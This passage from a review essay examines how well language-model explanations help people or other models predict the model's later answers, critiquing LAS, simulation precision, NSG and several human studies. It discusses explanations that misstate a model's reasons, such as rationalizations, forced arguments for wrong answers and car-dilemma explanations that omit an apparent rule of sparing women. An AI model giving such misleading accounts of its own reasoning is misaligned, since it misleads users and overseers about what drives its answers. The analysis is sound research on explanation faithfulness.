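where σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of the effects in the non-leaking and leaking groups, and n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. Suppose both variances are 0.25. If SNLI's 9,824 test items split evenly between the groups, the 95% interval is about ±1.0 point. If only 1% of the explanations don't leak, it is about ±5.0 points. The published SNLI intervals follow this pattern, and the two rationalizing designs have by far the widest. On SNLI's development set, a separate sample of about the same size, MT-RA's interval was ±8.59.

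On CommonsenseQA, MT-RA's explanations leaked 85.58% of the time, which leaves 137 of the 950 items in the non-leaking group. The simulator mispredicted 73 items in total when it had both the question and the explanation. Most of those errors were probably on non-leaking items, in which case it got roughly half of that group wrong.

A more serious problem is that the non-leaking group includes both explanations that give no hint of the model's answer and explanations that point clearly to a different one, like the garden shed. Hase and colleagues wanted to know how informative explanations are when they don't give the answer away. Including explanations that point to a different answer distorts that measurement, because they usually make the simulator's predictions less accurate, even when it also has the question.

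Hase and colleagues give a causal argument for grouping explanations by leakage. They treat leakage as a separate route from the explanation to a correct prediction, and they hold it fixed to isolate the effect of the explanation's content. But the content also determines whether the explanation leaks. Grouping by leakage therefore partly groups explanations by whether they agree with the model, which is much of what the score is supposed to measure.

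This works against designs that don't show the writer the answer. MT-RA is given the answer, so its explanations are unlikely to support a different one, and those that don't leak the answer should mostly be vague. MT-RE's non-leaking explanations will include many that contradict its answer, and LAS gives the non-leaking group half the weight however small it is. On SNLI, the simulator correctly predicted 93.72% of MT-RE's answers and 93.87% of ST-RE's when given the question and explanation, yet the two LAS scores are more than 16 points apart. Some of that gap could come from how predictable each model was without explanations, but the weighting probably accounts for much of it.

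*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) raises a different doubt about the adjustment, which is that very common leakage may overwhelm the effect of averaging the two groups.

The direction of the result holds despite these caveats. The rationalizing design has a higher LAS than its reasoning counterpart in all twelve comparisons (two pairs, two datasets, three runs), and ST-RA's interval lies entirely above ST-RE's on both datasets. Raw accuracy, which is calculated without splitting examples into groups, is also higher for the rationalizing designs. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator predicted 88.53% of ST-RA's answers and 92.31% of MT-RA's, against 82.21% for ST-RE and 81.05% for MT-RE. The results for forced explanations, which involve no leakage adjustment, show that arguing for the wrong answer misleads readers on new questions too.

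The size of the advantage is much less certain, because ST-RA's interval on SNLI became so wide when RoBERTa replaced T5. The scores also don't show that the rationalizing designs gave better reasons, since explanations that only restate the answer can score well too.

### What carries over to the next question

An explanation written to fit an answer can reveal that answer and a consideration that supports it. That is enough to predict the model's answer to the same question. To predict its answer to a different question, the reader needs to know what in a question affects the model's answer, and the explanation may leave that out.

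Siegel and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, a caption about an older man sweeping the ground while somebody enters a building. The model had to say whether "An older man is outdoors" follows. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that he could be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers added the single word "greyish" to describe the building, the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

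Each explanation supports its answer, and neither is absurd. But a reader who saw only the one about the greyish building would wrongly expect the model to say "entailment" for the original caption too, because the explanation does not include the word that changed the answer.

People have the same difficulty. Hong and Roth asked participants who were predicting GPT-4's answers to write down how they made each guess. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question. One participant read that school lunch programmes serve eligible students and used this to work out what GPT-4 would say about students who are guaranteed a lunch. Another explanation said that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". When the follow-up question changed a condition, the participant did not know whether GPT-4 would still say yes.

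An explanation can also give readers a criterion that GPT-4 doesn't use. One participant read a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

People's after-the-fact reasons can become predictive in another way. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people who make up reasons for their actions often later adopt those reasons. He thinks this is useful because it turns information implicit in habits, instincts and social norms into explicit beliefs and desires. If he is right, a made-up reason can help a listener predict the speaker even if it played no part in the original act, because the speaker will act on it from then on.

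The T5 designs have no such mechanism. Writing an explanation doesn't change the network's weights, so it has no effect on how the model answers the next question in a fresh input. The same is true of a prompted model in a new conversation. In both cases, an explanation can help predict later answers only if it describes something that was already in the model.

Cushman's account is also disputed as a description of people. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that he goes too far in claiming that rationalizations are mostly right on average, and that the usefulness of rationalizing depends on the domain. Stafford's *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* questions how strong the evidence is that people rationalize in this way at all.

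*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from explanations that models gave after the fact. Simulators predicted how the outputs of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would change when the input changed, both with the original transcript alone and with the model's explanation of its behaviour added. Across five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, explanations from the models before any special training did not improve predictions. Mayne and colleagues did find gains, perhaps because the tasks differed.

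### Prompted models

In 2020 the designs that fitted the explanation to the answer clearly did better. In later tests of prompted models, explaining before answering had no clear advantage over explaining afterwards. Chen and colleagues expected chain of thought to do better than post-hoc explanation, because it comes before the answer and can shape it. When they compared the two in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulation precision differed by little more than a point on average, and neither order was better on both tasks. Hong and Roth, who used language models as simulators and also predicted Llama 3.3, found post-hoc explanations ahead by about a point or less. Siegel and colleagues tested faithfulness instead, by inserting words and checking whether the explanation mentioned the ones that changed the answer, and found that explaining first did not make the models more faithful.

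One likely reason is that neither order repeats MT-RE's mistake. A prompted model that explains first can use the explanation when it answers, and one that answers first can use the answer when it explains, so the explanation will usually support the answer in both cases. But an explanation that supports the answer may not help people predict how the model will answer the next question, and changing the order does little to help with that.

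## Tests in which people read the explanations

In the LAS study, T5 models made nearly all the predictions, and the researchers themselves made predictions on only 600 items. Chen and colleagues instead had people read explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for their answers to StrategyQA questions. They also asked people to answer the same kind of question and explain their answers. Readers predicted further answers with 91.5% precision from human explanations and 82.8% from GPT-4's. But they were predicting people's answers in the first case and GPT-4's in the second, so the difference is not clear evidence that human explanations work better.

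### From an explanation to a precision score

Chen and colleagues prompt a model to answer a StrategyQA question and explain its answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then write ten follow-up yes/no questions that the explanation should help to answer. Three crowd workers read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and mark each follow-up as "yes", "no" or impossible to infer. The model then answers the follow-ups, and the researchers count how often the workers' answers matched the model's.

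Readers must accept the model's claims, even false ones, and fill any gaps with correct facts. In one training example, the model's explanation is that Olympus Mons, a volcano on Mars, is about 22 kilometres tall, so it would stick out of the Mariana Trench. The follow-up question is whether it would stick out of the Japan Trench. The explanation doesn't include that trench's depth, so readers look it up (about 8 kilometres) and infer that the model would answer "yes".

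Let C\* be the set of follow-up questions for which the reader could infer an answer. For a question x′ in that set, h(x′) is the reader's inference and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share that match:

precision = (1/|C\*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)], over all x′ in C\*

Precision alone would reward an explanation that settles only near-copies of the original question. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure simulation generality, which is high when the questions in C\* differ from one another:

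generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″), over all pairs of different questions in C\*

Here α is a similarity score for two questions, based on shared phrases, shared words or similarity of meaning. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it supports a wider range of questions. Among model-written explanations, generality and precision were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.05.

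The readers could infer an answer to only about 59% of the follow-ups, so precision excludes roughly four in ten. They also often disagreed with each other, although each had passed an exam with at least 9 of 11 correct answers. Their agreement on StrategyQA, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was about 0.50. GPT-4 agreed with the readers almost as well as they agreed with each other.

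### What the human score measures

For the human comparison, annotators wrote explanations for StrategyQA questions, and GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions based on those explanations. The same annotators then answered the follow-ups, and Chen and colleagues counted how often these answers matched what a reader had inferred. Readers who inferred an answer were wrong 8.5% of the time about people and 17.2% of the time about GPT-4, a statistically significant difference of 8.7 points (p < 0.001).

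The readers in this comparison were probably people. The paper calls them only "the simulator" at that point, but it says elsewhere that people filled this role in all the StrategyQA experiments. The conference poster by Chen and colleagues likewise mentions automated readers for only one dataset.

People's later answers fit their explanations better than GPT-4's fit its own. But no reader used a human explanation to predict GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that people would explain GPT-4 better than it explains itself.

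Two features of the test probably favoured the human explainers. Readers filled gaps in an explanation with ordinary human knowledge, which human explainers are more likely to share. The human explainers had also just written their explanations and could keep their later answers consistent with them, whereas GPT-4 answered questions without its earlier explanations in the prompt. Cushman's account of rationalization describes a similar effect, in which people may adopt a reason after giving it.

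The comparison also has no baseline, since nobody predicted the follow-up answers without an explanation. People's answers may simply be easier to guess. In the table below, the baselines are made up and the scores with explanations are the published ones:

| | Predicting people | Predicting GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the explanation (made up) | 85.0% | 70.0% |
| Right with the explanation | 91.5% | 82.8% |
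| Gain | 6.5 points | 12.8 points |
| Share of the possible gain | 43% | 43% |

With these baselines, GPT-4's explanations would add about twice as many points as the human ones, but the normalized gain (NSG) would be the same for both. The published scores are also compatible with other baselines that would favour the human explanations.

The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Chen and colleagues also had the models choose the more helpful of two replies to an online post, with GPT-4 as the reader:

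| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Precision was higher for choosing replies, even though the models got fewer of those items right (66.7%, against 75.9% on StrategyQA). Chen and colleagues suggest that models may use a simpler decision process for this task. Precision may also be higher because the choices are easy to guess. In one sample follow-up, somebody asks how to print a design on a T-shirt. One reply gives specific instructions, and the other suggests looking for videos on YouTube. Most people could predict the model's choice without reading an explanation.

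GPT-4's explanations scored 5 to 7 points higher than GPT-3.5's on both tasks, but this too could be because GPT-4's answers are easier to predict. In the table, post-hoc explanations score slightly higher than chain of thought on StrategyQA and slightly lower on choosing replies, but the paper's text gives the opposite order for both tasks.

Precision does detect very bad explanations, since it dropped 45 points for forced ones. But that drop is much larger than any difference between the ordinary explanations, so it is weak evidence that precision can rank explanations of similar quality.

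### Predicting GPT-4 with and without its explanation

Hong and Roth supplied the missing baseline by having people predict GPT-4's answers first without its explanations and then with them. Their 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often. They had to choose yes or no every time and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

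Hong and Roth suspected that the choice of follow-up questions would affect the result. Three language models wrote some of the questions, as in Chen and colleagues' study. The others came from editing the original question in one of four ways. A presupposition flip changes a condition, contextualization adds a relevant fact, and lexical substitution replaces a key term. Scalar adjustment makes a word such as "all" stronger or weaker, so "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"

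| Follow-up questions | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

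Each kind has 100 questions, so the overall gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test. Because participants predicted the same answers twice, the result of a test would depend on how many predictions changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. A gain of 14 would be just significant if 27 improved and 13 got worse (p ≈ 0.04), but not if 40 improved and 26 got worse (p ≈ 0.11). These calculations treat all 700 predictions as independent, but each participant made many of them and each original question had seven follow-ups, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

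The published figures are not enough to distinguish the two-point gain from zero. The six-point gain for contextualization is uncertain too. On 100 questions, it would give p = 0.03 if it came from six improvements and no losses, but p = 0.07 if it came from seven improvements and one loss. It is also the largest of seven results, so chance probably accounts for part of it.

Even a real gain might not come from the explanations. Participants always saw them on their second attempt, so some might have improved just by thinking again. No control group made a second prediction without an explanation.

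Readers' confidence in their predictions rose by more than one point on a five-point scale, with little or no improvement in accuracy. That could be worse than having no explanation for someone deciding when to rely on a model.

Hong and Roth identify four kinds of case in the participants' notes on their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 applied again, as in the school-lunch example. They made no difference when the follow-up was so similar to the original that participants already expected the same answer. For instance, one participant noted that an explanation about harbour seals at a Washington zoo only supported a guess they had already made.

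Explanations were also of little use when the follow-up changed an important condition. GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It explained that Oscars have a different shape and purpose and that the game would probably damage them. The follow-up asked about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes the objection about shape but not the others, so a reader can't tell from the explanation how GPT-4 will answer. On questions of this kind, participants did worse than a coin toss both with and without explanations.

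In the fourth kind of case, as in the police work example, a persuasive detail led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. These errors help explain how accuracy could stay nearly flat while individual predictions changed.

### Why language models seemed to gain far more

Hong and Roth repeated the test with two language models as readers. On average, explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 raised accuracy by about 30 points for gpt-3.5-turbo and 15 points for the stronger gpt-4.1. Hong and Roth say gpt-4.1 gained less because it predicted better without explanations and so had less room to improve.

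These gains aren't comparable with the human one. People had to guess, but the models could decline to answer, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as an error. The models declined much less often once they had an explanation, so their accuracy rose even where their predictions were no better. The table covers only predictions of GPT-4:

| Reader | Share of questions attempted, without → with explanation | Gain on all questions (points) | Gain on attempted questions (points) |
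|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% → 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 53% → 84% | 30 | 2.1 |
| gpt-4.1 | 65% → 82% | 17 | 2.6 |

The figures for the two models are averages of the published results across both kinds of explanation and all seven kinds of question. They are approximate because a few published rows list more correct answers than attempts.

The last column may understate what the models gained, because with an explanation they attempted questions that they had previously declined, and those were probably harder. A fairer comparison would make the models guess every time, as people did. On follow-ups written by GPT-4, GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score from 47.6% to 80.7%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its score would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. Informed guesses would probably have reduced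 the gain further. The models may still have gained more than people did, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

The models were also poor substitutes for the human readers. On the questions that both answered, gpt-3.5-turbo made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, and gpt-4.1 did so about 57% of the time in both cases. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people more often in Chen and colleagues' study, but everyone in that study had detailed rules for drawing inferences and could skip questions.

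Explanations did make the models less likely to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer, most of all when that answer was wrong. In those cases, on follow-ups written by language models, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4.1 predicted a repeat 20 to 30 percentage points less often with explanations.

### Earlier tests of non-verbal explanations

Gains were also often small or uncertain in earlier tests with people, before language models wrote fluent explanations. In those tests, algorithms produced explanations as word weights, rules or highlighted parts of an image.

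Hase and Bansal compared five such methods in their forward and counterfactual tests. In 2,166 responses, 32 undergraduates predicted the same outputs before and after they saw explanations. The forward test included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs from the classifier, so students could not succeed by working out the correct label. In the counterfactual test, each edit to an input had an even chance of changing the output.

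Without explanations, the students predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly for film reviews and 70.7% for census records. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw explanations. It divides the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Method | What the reader sees | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the most important features | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
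| Anchor | A rule that usually guarantees the output | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | A similar example the model has learned | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | Edits that would change the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | A combination of all four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and the prototype method in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) gave significant gains. With 20 estimates, about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if none of the methods worked. The 95% intervals also extend roughly 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

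One of their failures resembles the police example. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it doesn't help predict the label of a review without that word. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students were right in 7 of 13 attempts. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish what is enough to produce an output from what is necessary for it. Free-text explanations often don't make this distinction either. Someone who reads GPT-4's reason for answering "yes" doesn't know whether it would answer "no" if that reason no longer held.

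Two years earlier, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, compared explanations with direct experience of a model, a neural network that answers questions about pictures. Each of 280 crowd workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 images. In one task they predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and in the other they predicted its exact answer. The first 50 images were for practice and the last 50 for the test.

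Some workers were told what Vicki had actually done after each practice prediction. This feedback raised their accuracy at predicting whether Vicki would answer correctly by about 13 percentage points, from a baseline of 62.7%, and their accuracy at predicting its exact answer from 21.3% to 51.1%. The workers had learned patterns in Vicki's answers: it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and tended to reply with something like "daytime" when asked for the time.

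The explanations showed workers Vicki's confidence in its top five answers or maps of the words and image areas it relied on. None of these significantly improved predictions, whether or not workers also had feedback. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

Workers saw explanations of the same answers they had to predict. Hase and Bansal later criticized this design because an explanation can give the answer away. That would normally exaggerate the benefit of explanations, so it is more striking that there was none. A heat map is different from a paragraph of reasons, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models. Still, if 50 examples with feedback can add 30 points, a test of written explanations should also check whether readers would learn more from a few of the model's answers.

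### Summaries and medical advice

Readers can't be expected to predict the exact words of a paragraph a model writes, as they could a yes/no answer. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether the content that an explanation leads readers to expect appears in the model's next output (*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*).

GPT-4 Turbo summarized news articles and explained what a summary should include, such as the key event or important quotations. It also gave medical advice and explained which details of the patient's question had led to it. The model then split each explanation into separate points and wrote new articles or patient questions to which the explanation should apply. For summaries, student annotators checked whether every point appeared in the new article. If so, precision was the share of those points that also appeared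 in the new summary:

precision = (points of the explanation found in the new output) / (all points of the explanation)

For medical advice, the annotators looked for the patient details in the new question and the recommendations in the new answer. They did not try to predict the output before seeing it, so the test measures how well a model's output matches its explanation and only indirectly how well a person could predict that output.

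Limpijankit and colleagues then ran a larger test on three models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator. Each cell gives precision for chain of thought, then for post-hoc explanations:

| Explained system | Annotator | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 81% / 89% | 51% / 59% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 84% / 78% | 46% / 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | 93% / 84% | 48% / 66% |
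| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4 Turbo | 74% / 66% | 56% / 66% |

Every model's behaviour matched its explanations better when it summarized news than when it gave medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues think that explanations may work better for tasks that depend on skill than for those that depend on knowledge. They also point out that a small detail can completely change medical advice. For example, someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but the advice changes if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement.

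The missing baseline is a problem here too, because the difference between the tasks could reflect how predictable their outputs are. Nearly every news summary mentions the key event, so a reader would expect that without any explanation. A recommendation to take a particular medical test is much harder to guess, so an explanation that predicts it half the time may be more informative.

Problems with the procedure add to the doubt. Annotators judged that GPT-4 Turbo had correctly split 96% of the explanations for summaries but only 57% of those for medical advice. Only 52 of the 90 new patient questions contained every detail that the explanation relied on. However, when Limpijankit and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the original explanation and had it write the new output to match, precision reached 100%. This suggests that the low medical scores do reflect answers that departed from the explanations.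 Each human score is based on at most 45 pairs of explanations and new inputs. The study did not test human-written explanations.

### One agent, two explainers

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had people predict the same system's behaviour from a human expert's explanations and from a language model's, a comparison that Chen and colleagues' study lacks. The system was a simulated rescue agent, not the language model that wrote the explanations.

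The agents move through a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, and a medic treats victims who may be trapped under it. Agents can follow different strategies. A searching engineer explores every room before clearing any rubble, while a rescuing engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds some. Both might move east from the same room, but their next moves could differ, so an observer who has seen only the move east may be unable to tell what comes next. Knowing the engineer's strategy often lets the observer predict it.

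A language model has the same difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues gave it more than the agent's moves. They first trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple checks, to imitate the agent. The tree for a searching engineer mainly checks whether rooms have been explored, and the tree for a rescuing engineer checks for rubble. For each move, they gave the language model the checks that led the tree to that move, a description of the environment and a few sample explanations, and the model explained the move in plain English.

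Twenty-nine participants watched an agent move and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. The explanation came from one of four sources:

- the language model, using the decision tree's checks
- the language model, using samples of the agent's behaviour without the tree
- a template that put the tree's checks into words
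- a human domain expert

People made significantly better predictions with the language model's explanations based on the tree than with no explanation, the template, or the explanations based on samples. The size of the benefit is unclear. According to the main text, these explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation, but the appendix gives about 4 for the comparison with the template and about 14 for the comparison with no explanation. The benefit is significant either way, unlike the gain in Hong and Roth's study.

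Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the human expert and the language model with the tree (p = 0.455). They had predicted this and treat it as support for the view that the language model matches the expert. The evidence is thin because the test uses only the 16 cases in which a participant predicted correctly with one explanation and wrongly with the other. The p-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, but it doesn't show which explainer did better. Even a split of 12 to 4 would not have been significant (p = 0.08), so the test could have missed a sizeable advantage for either explainer.

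Participants still preferred the expert's explanations. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) had compared the same kinds of explanation with 40 participants and found no such preference. That study asked people which explanation was more helpful and did not test their predictions.

The language model's success depended heavily on the decision tree. In a separate test, a human expert checked GPT-4's explanations of 20 moves that searching agents had made but rescuing agents could also have made. GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in 90% of cases when given the tree's checks, but in none when given samples of the agent's behaviour, because it assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people. The human expert had a similar advantage, as *Understanding Your Agent* describes its expert as having full knowledge of the agent's behaviour.

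Both explainers were therefore like the person in the made-up classifier example who studies the classifier and describes what it does. They wrote about the rule behind the agent's moves, which also determines its next move.

Even an explanation based on the tree can leave out what the reader needs. The checks concern only the current move. In another test, GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action from its own explanation. When a rescuing agent was one step from reaching a goal, GPT-4 was right only 40% of the time, because the explanation covered that goal and seldom what the agent would do afterwards.

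The human explanations in this comparison all came from one expert, and the participants were all university students. The agents' strategies were simple enough to state in a sentence, which is rarely true of a large language model's. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for a language model, in which people would predict its answers either from its own explanations or from those of someone who has studied it.

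## Large tests with language models as predictors

Language models can make far more predictions than Hong and Roth's 28 students did. Mayne and colleagues had five models predict the answers of 18 language models, about 400,000 times with the models' self-explanations and 400,000 times without. The self-explanations clearly improved the predictions. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each self-explanation with one written by another model, which is close to the missing comparison between a language model's own explanations and an outsider's.

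### Profiles that differ in one or two details

The models being explained ranged from Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small open-weight model, to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They answered two-choice questions about short profiles, such as whether a man in his forties with chest pain has heart disease. Other datasets cover diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income in the 1994 US census, employees who may be about to leave, and bank customers who may have opened a savings deposit. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. With each answer, the models gave an explanation and a list of the factors that mattered most.

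For the follow-up question, Mayne and colleagues looked for another profile in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient with the same symptoms but higher cholesterol and blood pressure. They preferred this to editing profiles because edits can produce impossible people. One earlier method, applied to their data, created a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of profiles from each dataset. Five of the datasets contain real records, the employee data are synthetic, and a program generated the car dilemmas.

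The predictors were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each received the first profile, the explained model's answer to it and the second profile, and predicted the model's answer to the second profile, once without the explanation and once with it. The instructions described the author of the first answer as a doctor, an analyst or another evaluator and did not mention a language model.

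### How much of the possible gain the explanations delivered

The formula for normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible gain that an explanation delivered, is:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictors' average accuracies with and without the explanation. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.00% to 81.38%:

NSG = (0.8138 − 0.7400) / (1 − 0.7400) = 0.0738 / 0.2600 ≈ 0.284

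The explanations therefore removed about 28% of the predictors' errors. NSG divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, so it can rank two models differently than the raw gain does. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations added slightly more accuracy than Gemini 3 Flash's (8.1 points against 7.8), but Flash has the higher NSG (30.8% against 28.4%) because its answers were easier to predict without explanations.

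All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen 3 models generally scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

NSG varied more between datasets than between models. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where some explanations made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%). Mayne and colleagues also tried written questions about social stereotypes, on which Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. The medical profiles probably suit explanations unusually well. If an explanation attributes a model's answer to a patient's glucose level, the reader can look up the glucose level in the next profile, whereas a moral principle is harder to apply to a new case.

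The two stronger predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, improved by about 5 points, while the three open-weight predictors improved by 11 or 12. The stronger two started from a higher baseline, but their NSG, calculated from the published accuracies, was still only 23% or 24%, compared with 33% to 36% for the others.

Without explanations, all five predictors guessed too often that the second answer would differ from the first, and much of the gain came from correcting this bias. It is the opposite of the anchoring that Hong and Roth describe. On pairs where the explained model kept its answer, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it.

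That is an improvement of 17.2 points on those pairs, while gpt-oss-20b's overall gain was 10.9 points. If the explained models kept their answer on more than about 63% of all pairs, the explanations must have made gpt-oss-20b worse at spotting changes. This is an inference from the published averages, but a share above 63% would not be surprising for profiles that differ in at most two features. An explanation could improve predictions of unchanged answers just by making the first answer look well supported, without revealing which details would change it.

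### Explanations that left every predictor wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened with 15.1% of the explanations by Qwen 3 0.6B and 5.8% to 8.8% of those by the proprietary models they list. The definition does not require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct an error rather than caused one.

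In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose to continue, explaining that when a car cannot brake, staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. In the follow-up question, the women were in the car and the men were on the crossing, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same two answers and a similar explanation. The two answers fit a rule of sparing the women, which neither model's explanation mentions.

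Hidden bias does not seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations, however. In the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the second profile differed in race, sex or age, but in the breast cancer data they were 1.83 times as likely to mislead when it differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter for the task.

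Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the models stated high confidence and by 4.5 points when they stated low confidence, so stated confidence gives readers some warning that an explanation may help less. This pattern was consistent for the proprietary models but not for the small open-weight ones, and the models seldom reported low confidence.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

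Self-explanations may improve predictions without reflecting any special self-knowledge, because any sensible argument for the same answer might help as much. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The predictors, which came from neither model's family, still had to predict the original model's behaviour. The test used only the three best models of each family.

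The first three columns of figures are published. The last is the second divided by the first.

| Explained models | NSG, own explanations | NSG, outsiders' explanations | Advantage of own (points) | Share of the gain that outsiders kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
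| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

Self-explanations had a small but statistically significant advantage in all five model families. Without explanations, the predictors were wrong about GPT-5 models roughly 29% of the time, so an advantage of 4.3 points of NSG means about 1.2 more correct predictions in every 100. For Gemma 3, the advantage is about half a prediction in every 100.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. This information could come from the reasoning that many of these models write out before they answer, which only the model itself can use when explaining its answer. But explanations from the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out such reasoning, also had an advantage.

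An example from the employee data shows how a model's own explanation can help predict its behaviour. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a badly paid saleswoman in her thirties, with at most two years at her company, would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the strongest reason, while Sonnet cited low pay in an entry-level job for somebody of her age and education. The woman in the follow-up profile had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they read that model's explanation, and all five were wrong when they read the other model's.

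Such cases cannot be very common, or explanations from other models would have kept much less of the gain. Perhaps models that agree on an answer usually rely on the same features, so one model's reasons also describe another's. Or perhaps a decent argument for the first answer was enough to stop the predictors from expecting a change. The published results cannot distinguish between these possibilities. A further control could do so by giving the predictor a text of similar length that restates the answer without reasons.

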